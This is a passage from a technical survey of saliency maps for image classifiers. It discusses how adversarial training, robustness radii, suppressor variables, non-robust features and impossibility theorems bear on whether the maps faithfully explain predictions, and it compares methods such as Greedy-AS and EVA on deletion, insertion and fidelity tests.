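Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the boundary's normal by at most λ times the distance to the boundary. A robust network has a more distant boundary, so the bound improves only if λ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows. In their ImageNet experiment, the average difference between the ordinary gradient and the one at the boundary was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50 and 0.41 for one trained to resist changes of up to 3 in L2. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so Wang and colleagues must have compared the maps without rescaling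 them to that length. Robust training usually makes gradients smaller, which could account for part of the fall even if the directions agreed no better.

They also measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside a box around the object, averaged over 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Map | Standard ResNet50 | Robust ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
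| Integrated gradients from a baseline image | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Taking the gradient at the nearest boundary did not change how much of the map's score fell inside the box. Wang and colleagues infer that one piece of the boundary holds too little information, so they prefer to average gradients along a line. Averaging increased the share inside the box, but on the standard network SmoothGrad did as well without searching for an adversarial example. More of every map's score fell inside the box when the network was robust. Wang and colleagues caution that the boxes are imperfect evidence because some miss relevant objects and others include large areas of background.

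### Realistic and unrealistic changes

Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like realistic photographs. Researchers often picture these realistic images as a thin surface, the "data manifold". A change can move an image along this surface to another realistic image, or off the surface. Training images lie on the surface, so training does little to constrain how an ordinary network behaves off it.

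In 2023 Srinivas and colleagues used this picture to explain the maps of robust networks. In their account, a robust network responds less to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it, a property they call off-manifold robustness. The network's gradient therefore lies close to the surface and looks like a realistic change to the image.

Two linear classifiers can illustrate the idea. Suppose that two pixels have equal values in every realistic image, and that both are 0.5 in the image to explain.

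| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
| Margin at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient map | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| L2 robustness radius | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Nearest tie | (0.35, 0.55) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The classifiers give identical scores to every realistic image, because both margins reduce to 2x₁ − 0.5 when the pixels are equal. But A's margin also changes sharply when the pixels differ. Its nearest tie is an unrealistic image, and its map makes the two pixels appear to have opposite effects. B's margin doesn't depend on the difference between the pixels, so its nearest tie is a realistic, darker image. B's map is easier to interpret, and its radius is more than twice as large as A's.

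Elliott and colleagues had a similar aim. They suggested that searching only among realistic images would produce larger and more representative changes, but nobody at the time could describe the set of realistic images well enough for ordinary photographs. They offered the hidden-layer penalty as an easier way to discourage changes that make an image unrealistic. Training a robust network instead changes how the classifier responds to unrealistic images.

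### What adversarial training does to the maps

The improvement in localisation depends on the type of map. Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine mapping methods on 12 ImageNet networks, comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. Gradient-based maps located objects significantly better on the robust networks, but maps from Grad-CAM and from methods that mask the image did not. If the main effect of adversarial training were to make the networks rely more on the object, the masking maps should have improved too. The result fits better with adversarial training removing noise from the gradient, though the masks may be too coarse to show a change in what the networks rely on.

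Brain scans allow a stricter test because researchers can create artificial ones with a known signal. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, generated noisy 32 × 32 images in three classes. Small bright squares represented active areas of the brain. Some squares appeared in only one class, some in two and some in all three. A square present in every class cannot help tell the classes apart, so the correct map for a class is its pattern minus the average pattern. In a second version, they moved each square by up to one pixel in either direction, differently for each simulated person.

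McClure and colleagues measured how closely each map correlated with the correct one. Adversarially trained networks generally did better than the others, including networks trained with random noise. But when the squares stayed in place, a simple classifier that compares each image with the class averages did best, because averaging 1,000 noisy images almost recovers the true pattern. It lost this advantage when the squares moved.

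They repeated the comparison on brain activity from 965 people doing seven kinds of task, using each person's own scans to estimate the correct maps. The adversarially trained deep network had the best maps and was almost as accurate as the ordinary one (98.07% against 98.39%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

This is better evidence than a box around a dog, because the researchers knew which pixels in the artificial images carried information. But a network can ignore some of that information and still be accurate. Every model classified every artificial test image correctly, even though their maps differed widely. If a network used only one of two informative squares, a faithful map would leave the other dark and score worse in this test.

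*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) examined the side effects of adversarial training by comparing an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing step. The smoothing step blurs the grids of hidden-unit outputs near the start of the network, mixes the blurred grids and adds the result to the originals. The comparison used FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). The table gives the results for simple gradient maps.

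| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST: instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
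| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

A map is sparser when it concentrates its score on fewer pixels. Instability compares how much the map changes with how much the network's output changes, and a lower value is better. Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable in this sense, and smoothing restored some of the lost stability. The maps did become steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images.

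They also ran a faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked pixels. On ImageNette, the simple gradient scored 0.13 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, and 0.19 with smoothing. On FMNIST, integrated gradients scored 0.32 for the ordinary network, 0.31 for the adversarially trained one, and 0.28 with smoothing. The claim that smoothing preserves faithfulness is roughly right on average, but not for every map and dataset.

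Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated all three networks' maps for 20 images without knowing which network had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand.

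These ratings measure plausibility, because the students had no way to check what the networks relied on. The students trusted the ordinary network least, which is a little worrying because it was about ten percentage points more accurate on FMNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets the images came from.

### Which model does the map explain?

One objection to training a robust network first is that its map doesn't explain the ordinary network it replaced. Classifiers A and B agree on every realistic image, but someone who used B's map to explain A would wrongly conclude that raising the second pixel helps the prediction. A clearer map could then hide behaviour that an engineer needs to find.

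Evidence from trained networks supports this objection. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared six mapping methods on three datasets of everyday objects. The pixel-importance rankings for adversarially trained networks correlated only weakly with those for ordinary networks. The rankings for two networks trained with different kinds of attack matched each other much more closely, and even more closely than those for two ordinary networks.

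Santos and colleagues argue from the formula for linear classifiers that similarly robust networks should have similar maps. But equal robustness on one image isn't enough. For a two-pixel image with both pixels at 0.5, linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no constant term have the same radius, but their maps have no pixel in common. The argument holds only if the radii match on essentially all images, which their experiments do not establish.

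Santos and colleagues also marked out the object by hand in 1,200 photographs. For five of the six methods, robust networks gave the object more weight relative to the background. They mention an earlier study by Moayeri and colleagues that found robust networks more sensitive to the background, and question its statistical reliability. But if robust training changes which parts of the picture a network uses, the objection is stronger, because the new map then describes a different way of classifying the image.

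Defenders of robust training can reply that people should use the robust network itself. The map then describes the deployed classifier, and the objection no longer applies. This is sensible where robustness is valuable anyway, as in a car. SmoothGrad offers a similar option without retraining. According to Wang and colleagues, its map is the exact gradient of a classifier that averages the original network's scores over noisy copies of the image, so one could deploy that averaged classifier.

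The amount of accuracy lost by making a network robust varies greatly. McClure and colleagues' network lost almost none on brain scans, but in the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 56.3%. Networks trained on both ordinary and altered images reached about 77% and still classified roughly 70% of attacked images correctly, but their maps were no better than those of the networks trained on altered images alone.

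## The case that these maps show weak points, not reasons

A sceptic can accept every radius in a saliency map as exact and still deny that the map explains the prediction. A small radius shows where a small change to the image would alter the prediction, but the classifier may not have relied mainly on that part of the image. Pulling a chain until it breaks similarly identifies the weakest link, even though every link carries the same load. The classifier computed its answer from the image it received, whereas an adversarial example is a different image, which an attacker chose because it lies just across a class boundary. Better attacks and proofs can make the radii more accurate, but they do not answer this objection, which concerns what a radius measures.

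### Contribution, sensitivity and information

A pixel can be called important in three senses. It may have contributed a lot to the classifier's score, compared with some other value it could have had (contribution). A small change to it may be enough to change the classifier's answer (sensitivity). Or it may reveal a lot about the true class (information). Radius methods measure sensitivity. Contribution and sensitivity depend on the classifier, while information depends only on the data.

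Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a dataset in which only the polar bears appear with snow. A classifier could identify every polar bear correctly by detecting only the snow. The bear and the snow both carry information about the class, but a faithful map for this classifier would mark only the snow.

### A black pixel with a large weight

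In the three-pixel example, a black third pixel with a weight of −4 had the same radius as the second pixel, 0.5, although it added nothing to the sum.

The reply was that a pixel's darkness can be evidence, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose we record the third pixel's darkness instead of its brightness, so that black becomes 1. The margin is now 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 8, and the third pixel contributes 4. The classifier still gives the same answer for every picture, and the radius is still 0.5. The contribution was zero only because we stored black as 0. Contribution always compares a pixel with some alternative value, and making this pixel black instead of white raises the margin by 4.

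A corner pixel that is black in every training image is a better example for the sceptic. When a linear classifier learns by gradient descent, each image shifts a pixel's weight in proportion to the pixel's value, which is zero for black. The corner pixel's weight therefore stays at its random starting value, unless training also includes a penalty that shrinks all weights. If that weight is large and negative, the pixel has a small radius and looks bright on the map, even though its blackness is not evidence for any class, because it is black in every image. A small radius can therefore mean either that the classifier learned to rely on the pixel being black or that training never changed the pixel's weight.

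### Two pixels that are each enough

Suppose a classifier gives its answer whenever max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 is positive, and both pixels are white (value 1). If either pixel goes black, the other keeps the score at 0.5. For the score to fall to zero, both pixels must fall to 0.5, which is an L2 distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. The table shows the results of the methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
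|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the single-pixel radius | 0 | 0 |
| Largest fall in confidence from changing one pixel (L0-TRE) | 0 | 0 |
| First-round Greedy-AS coefficient, with infinite radii set to 4 | −1.65 | −1.65 |
| VeriX, any pixel value allowed, pixel 1 visited first | Free | Keep |
| VeriX, any pixel value allowed, pixel 2 visited first | Keep | Free |
| Share of abductive explanations that contain the pixel | 1/2 | 1/2 |

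The single-pixel maps are blank, although the prediction depends only on these two pixels. Measuring how far the score falls corrected the ranking for a linear classifier, but it does not help here, because changing one pixel has no effect on the score. The sceptic is right that such maps show weak points rather than reasons, since both pixels support the prediction but neither is a weak point by itself.

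The set-based methods find the pair, but their scores can fail to show how the two pixels work together. If we replace max with min, so that the classifier needs both pixels to be bright, the Greedy-AS coefficients become −1.75 each. The two maps would look almost identical, although the max classifier needs only one bright pixel. The restricted radii differ, because changing a single pixel can flip the min classifier at a distance of 0.5, but averaging the radii into one score per pixel removes this difference.

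VeriX frees whichever pixel it visits first, so its map leaves out a pixel that would be enough for the prediction by itself.

Photographs can contain the same kind of redundancy. Dabkowski and Gal show a picture of several seals. The smallest region that was enough to make the classifier over 90% confident contained part of one seal's face, but the smallest region whose removal destroyed the prediction was much larger. They recommend looking for a region that is both small and sufficient for the prediction, and whose removal also destroys it, for much the same reason that Hsieh and colleagues use both an attack criterion and an anchor criterion.

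### A pixel that carries no information about the class

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a case that one of them, Stefan Haufe, had described with other colleagues in 2014. In a medical version, a classifier has to tell a tumour (z = 1) from healthy tissue (z = −1). One pixel records z plus background glare, x₁ = z + η, and another records only the glare, x₂ = η. The score x₁ − x₂ cancels the glare and equals z, so the classifier is always right. The second pixel is useless by itself, because the glare is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

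The table describes a scan with a tumour and a glare of 0.5, ignoring any limits on pixel values.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the score (weight × value) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Single-pixel radius | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance with the class | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three notions of importance gives a different answer. The nearest tie in L2 distance is (1, 1), and reaching it changes both pixels by the same amount. Wilming and colleagues show more generally that whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the smallest change that switches the class must alter the suppressor.

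The suppressor can even look like the more important pixel. In their general version, the best possible classifier gives the suppressor a weight c × s₁/s₂ times the other pixel's in size, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. In one illustration, with a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.01, so the suppressor has the slightly smaller radius. They add that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the other pixel's, which would make its radius less than half as large.

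This doesn't make the map unfaithful, because the classifier does subtract the second pixel, and raising that pixel by 1 produces a tie. If the glare follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that used only the sign of the first pixel would be right 84% of the time instead of always. Wilming and colleagues find that a deletion test also rates the suppressor as important, and they count this against such tests, but a test of faithfulness should rate a pixel as important if the classifier uses it.

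The map does mislead anyone who reads it as a map of the disease. A doctor might look for signs of the tumour in the background. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist might notice only the familiar patterns in a saliency map, which would reinforce false beliefs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly points out that counterfactual explanations will often include suppressors, although manipulating a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world. Changing the glare in an image, for example, would not change the patient's disease.

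The suppressor has no influence on the disease, but changing it while the other pixel stays the same changes the classifier's decision. Wilming and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it would be an error to conclude that the suppressor causally influences that decision.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced the criterion that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, along with a benchmark on which many popular methods did badly. One method that passes maps each pixel's covariance with the classifier's output, which gives 1 and 0 here. It needs the training data, whereas a radius needs only the classifier and one image.

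The criterion can miss pixels that matter only in combination. Suppose two pixels are each white half the time, independently, and the class depends on whether exactly one of them is white. Neither pixel alone has any association with the class, so both would count as unimportant under the criterion, even though nobody could classify the image without them. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that complex settings need clearer definitions of importance.

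### The charge that attacks exploit artefacts

Another objection, from Dabkowski and Gal, is that every edit to an image adds evidence as well as removing it. Covering something with a green patch may suggest grass, which makes "giraffe" more likely. A program that searches for the most damaging edit can exploit this effect. In their example, a classifier confidently recognises a photograph as a tabby cat, but a jagged mask that changes the photograph almost imperceptibly completely destroys the prediction. They conclude that such masks make very poor explanations.

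"Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers" takes several precautions against adversarial artefacts in its masks. It replaces masked pixels with a blurred copy of the image or a random colour with added noise, rather than blacking them out. It also penalises jagged masks, and it trains a second network to produce masks for all images, because a search on one image tends to overfit to that image. An attack for measuring a radius takes none of these precautions. It looks for the smallest change that works, however jagged.

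*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) objects more generally to any explanation that relies on images unlike the classifier's training data. It describes the classifier's behaviour on such images as "ill-defined". Its own method fills the masked regions with a generative model.

A classifier's output is well defined for every image, even if it isn't sensible on unrealistic ones. In the previous section, classifier A's nearest tie was at an unrealistic image. A's radius describes A accurately, but it is little help in understanding how A distinguishes one realistic image from another.

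*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on a network that detects security flaws in computer code. On one piece of code, deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Random words cannot be the explanation, so a large fall in the score does not identify the reasons for a prediction. However, this is a single example from code, and the deletions were far larger than the changes in a typical attack.

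### Patterns that people cannot see

The best reply to the artefact charge is that noise-like changes may alter something the network uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over images x is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that is not robust, called a non-robust feature, helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

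Their main experiment tested whether networks learn such features from real photographs.

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change that causes an ordinary network to classify the image as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

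The new network did better than guessing, which suggests that adversarial changes are not meaningless quirks of the first network. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new network reached 63.3% when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random. It still reached 43.7% in a harder version, where they gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. An ordinary network reached 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network reached 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the harder version, while an ordinary network reached 96.6%.

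The new networks must have learned something from the adversarial changes that also holds for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. They add that methods that force explanations to look tidy hide features the network uses. This criticism applies to Dabkowski and Gal's smoothness penalty and to the hidden-layer penalty of Elliott and colleagues. The noise may also be less alien than it looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small patterns entangled with the larger ones people recognise.

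The experiment shows that many adversarial changes carry real information about the classes, but it does not show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a researcher who constructed some from which a new network learned nothing useful.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common this other kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial example for the original also changed the copies' average output. The score is about 1 if the example changes that output as much as switching between real images of the two classes does, and close to 0 if it barely changes it. They call examples near 0 "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. The table gives the percentage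 of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change allowed to a pixel | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

This matters for radius maps because a radius comes from the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, and bugs are most common among small changes. The attacks in the experiment could change every pixel and did not look for the exact minimum, so the percentages may differ for a restricted radius. The cutoff of 0.1 is also arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of example probably lie on a spectrum.

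The objection that these maps show artefacts is therefore partly right. A map that looks like noise can still be accurate, since the network may be using patterns that people can't see. But when the smallest change that flips the classification exploits a weakness in one set of weights that other copies of the network don't share, the map shows that weakness and probably not what the network learned to look for. Adversarial training means that larger changes are needed to exploit either the patterns or the weaknesses, but it does not remove this problem.

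Crawford and colleagues deliberately made adversarial examples that did not fool the other copies, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. About 86% of these examples went back to their original class, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's class. Someone making a radius map could apply the same changes to the adversarial examples behind it and discard those that go back to their original class.

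### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that whole families of saliency maps cannot answer the questions people ask of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the classifier's output for this image and its average output for a set of baseline images.
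- **Linearity.** If the classifier just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem shows that a feature's score from such a method cannot reliably distinguish between any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature. No rule for interpreting the score is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all the classifiers a moderately flexible type of network can represent.

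A score that satisfies completeness depends on a distant baseline, so it need not reflect what happens near the image. For example, two classifiers might each take a single pixel, whose value x is 0.5 in the image and 0 (black) in the baseline. The first classifier's output is 2x, which rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image and keeps rising. The second's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.3, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 0.5. Completeness gives the pixel a score of 1 in both cases, although brightening it slightly raises the first output and lowers the second.

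The theorem does not cover radius maps because they meet neither of its conditions, completeness and linearity. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the total that completeness requires but leaves every radius unchanged. Radius maps also fail linearity. In the three-pixel example, adding 3 to the second pixel's function has the same effect as changing the constant from −4 to −1. The first pixel's function stays the same, but its radius goes from 0.67 to infinity. Maps of the largest fall in the margin meet the linearity condition but are not complete. In the example with max(x₁, x₂), the falls add up to 0, although the score drops by 1 when both pixels go black.

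Escaping the theorem does not make a map informative, because a radius gives the size of a change but not its direction. If a pixel has a value of 0.5 and the margin is 1, weights of 4 and −4 both give a radius of 0.25, so the map looks the same whether brightening the pixel helps or hurts the prediction. The attack finds the direction, but a map that shows only the radius discards it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested five methods, none of them radius maps, on small image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. They checked whether each method's scores could predict two things: whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. All five did about as well as guessing, including the plain gradient, which the theorem does not cover.

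*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, and this does affect radius maps. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image. Classifiers with the margins 2x₁ − 0.5 and 2x₂ − 0.5 are then equally accurate, and training might produce either. When both pixels are at 0.5, the first classifier has a radius of 0.25 for pixel 1 and infinity for pixel 2, and the second has the reverse. Each map is faithful to its own classifier, but retraining could swap them. This is a serious problem for anyone using the maps to learn about the data, but not for studying one particular network.

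Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the classifier until the answer is clear. Their example is a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect, over 90% of the time, whether a 5% change to the watermark could move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so attacks and verifiers use more efficient searches than random sampling. The restricted radius of those ten pixels directly answers whether a small change to the watermark could alter the diagnosis, so the sceptic's objection does not apply to that question.

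## Do the maps pass tests of faithfulness?

Nobody has a list of the pixels a trained network relies on, so researchers have to test saliency maps indirectly. Some tests score a map with the same kind of attack that produced it. Others replace pixels and measure how the prediction changes. A third kind uses data designed so that the tester knows in advance which pixels matter. Researchers tested Greedy-AS and EVA mainly with attacks and pixel replacement, so the more independent tests provide little direct evidence about radius-based maps.

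### Scores on the criteria that Greedy-AS optimises

Greedy-AS chooses pixels for their effect on a restricted radius, and Hsieh and colleagues first scored it on restricted radii as well. The table gives the areas under their curves, averaged over 100 images per dataset. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

| Map | MNIST, attack (lower is better) | MNIST, anchor (higher is better) | ImageNet, attack (lower is better) | ImageNet, anchor (higher is better) |
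|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Expected gradients | 91.05 | 93.24 | 48.82 | 26.88 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Random ranking | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, which Hsieh and colleagues admit is unsurprising for a method designed to do well on these criteria. The result shows that the optimisation works, but not that the criteria measure what the network relies on.

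On the attack criterion for ImageNet, the plain gradient achieves 87% of the improvement that Greedy-AS makes over a random ranking, and the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient does well because it needs no baseline value. Another reason may be that ordinary ImageNet networks have very small radii, since the two kinds of map nearly agree when the class boundary is close to the image.

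The same attack, projected gradient descent, both produces the Greedy-AS map and scores it. Fel and colleagues point out that this biases the comparison. If the attack does badly on some set of pixels, Greedy-AS will tend to leave that set out, and the evaluation won't reveal the mistake.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with other values, a few per cent at a time, and records how far the classifier's score falls. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A good map should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

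Hsieh and colleagues first ran the insertion and deletion tests with random replacement values. On MNIST, Greedy-AS had the best score on both. On ImageNet, it had the best insertion score (183.66, against 150.81 for expected gradients; higher is better), but SHAP had the best deletion score (143.27, against 219.52 for Greedy-AS; lower is better). The deletion score of Greedy-AS did not differ significantly from that of the plain gradient (276.78).

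Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP won the deletion test by picking "adversarial artifacts", pixels that are easy to disrupt but mean nothing to a person. They note that SHAP's ImageNet maps look noisy, and that earlier researchers had found deletion tests to favour such pixels. They didn't test this explanation, and their results support it only in part. SHAP's insertion score of 28.06 was slightly worse than a random ranking's, which is consistent with its pixels being able to disrupt a prediction but not support one. But SHAP also did worse than a random ranking on the attack criterion, where it should have done well if small changes to those pixels were unusually disruptive. Perhaps only large changes to them disrupt the prediction.

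One could make the same accusation against Greedy-AS, which selects pixels because attacks on them succeed. Hsieh and colleagues reply that vulnerable regions may still be meaningful, but the evidence they offer is that their pictures look plausible.

Changing the value that replaces deleted pixels can reverse the ranking of the methods. The table shows areas under the deletion curve on MNIST, where lower is better. The counterfactual map is closely related to the radius maps because it comes from a search for a nearby image in another class that differs in a limited number of pixels.

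| Map | Black | Mid-grey | White | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 252.44 | 155.59 | 223.99 | 94.24 |
| SHAP | 66.36 | 271.11 | 647.68 | 213.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 134.64 | 258.50 | 372.18 | 150.90 |
| Counterfactual | 840.78 | 90.50 | 101.31 | 137.69 |
| Random ranking | 453.01 | 392.69 | 495.91 | 312.07 |

SHAP is the best method when pixels are replaced with black and worse than a random ranking when they are replaced with white, while the counterfactual map goes from worst to best. Blacking out a gap between a digit's strokes changes nothing, so marking gaps doesn't improve a map's score when the replacement is black. White replacements fill the gaps but leave the middles of the strokes unchanged.

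Hsieh and colleagues describe Greedy-AS as consistently among the top methods across replacement values. On MNIST, it came first or second in ten of twelve tests. In the other two, which used black replacements, it came fourth of nine methods on insertion and sixth on deletion. On ImageNet, SHAP's lead over Greedy-AS on deletion disappears at replacement values of 0.25 and above, and Greedy-AS loses its lead on insertion at 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Reporting results for only one replacement value could therefore make almost any of the methods look good.

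### EVA against ten other methods

Fel and colleagues compared EVA, which scores regions using worst-case bounds, with ten other methods, including Greedy-AS. They measured deletion, insertion, the attack criterion and "fidelity", averaging each score over 500 images and using random replacement values. To measure fidelity, they replaced random sets of 20% of the pixels and correlated the fall in the classifier's output with the total importance that the map gave those pixels.

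The table gives the results. RISE averages a classifier's outputs over randomly masked copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Dataset and test | EVA | Greedy-AS | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.260 | 0.185 (SmoothGrad) |
| MNIST: insertion (higher is better) | 0.736 | 0.497 | 0.633 (gradient) |
| MNIST: fidelity (higher is better) | 0.428 | 0.110 | 0.378 (gradient) |
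| MNIST: attack (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.070 (SmoothGrad) |
| CIFAR-10: deletion | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.171 (gradient) |
| CIFAR-10: insertion | 0.290 | 0.264 | 0.326 (Grad-CAM++) |
| CIFAR-10: fidelity | 0.352 | −0.003 | 0.157 (RISE) |
| CIFAR-10: attack | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 (gradient) |
| ImageNet: deletion | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.051 (SmoothGrad) |
| ImageNet: insertion | 0.289 | 0.047 | 0.285 (Grad-CAM++) |
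| ImageNet: fidelity | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.154 (RISE) |
| ImageNet: attack | 0.758 | 0.612 | 0.769 (gradient) |

EVA has the best score in six of the twelve rows. Its lead is clearest on MNIST, where verification works best. On ImageNet, where it depends heavily on sampling, it comes fifth on deletion and third on fidelity, though Fel and colleagues describe its fidelity result as second. Its fidelity there is close to zero, so the scores in its maps barely predict how far the output will fall when random pixels change.

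On CIFAR-10, 500 maps took 12.7 seconds with EVA, 4,618 with Greedy-AS and 0.16 with the plain gradient.

The attack criterion isn't an independent test of EVA either, because an idealised version of EVA provably finds the best set of pixels under that criterion in some cases. Greedy-AS still scores best on it for all three datasets. Greedy-AS's near-zero fidelity is less damaging than it looks, because fidelity assumes that the importance scores of several pixels add up to their joint effect, and Greedy-AS is meant only to put pixels in a useful order.

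The deletion and insertion results for Greedy-AS are harder to explain. With random replacement values, Hsieh and colleagues found it best on both tests for MNIST, while Fel and colleagues found it worst on both. On ImageNet insertion, it again ranked first in Hsieh and colleagues' results and last in Fel and colleagues' results.

The networks and settings differed. Fel and colleagues used fully connected layers instead of a convolutional network for MNIST, and VGG-16 instead of a ResNet for ImageNet. They ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 random subsets per round instead of 5,000, and chose 10% of the pixels at a time instead of 5%. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 1,000 measurements are barely enough to determine the regression, and the resulting map may be mostly noise. Each team was also testing its own new method against competitors. The published figures don't show whether the networks or the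 settings caused the reversal.

To find out whether proofs improve the maps, Fel and colleagues replaced EVA's bounds with random sampling.

| Version of EVA | Deletion | Insertion | Fidelity | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: bounds | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| MNIST: sampling | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10: bounds | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10: sampling | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.022 |

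The bounds help on deletion and insertion, but sampling does slightly better on the attack criterion for both datasets and on fidelity for CIFAR-10. Sampling took more than ten times as long, so in these tests speed may be a better reason than faithfulness to use bounds.

### Stability

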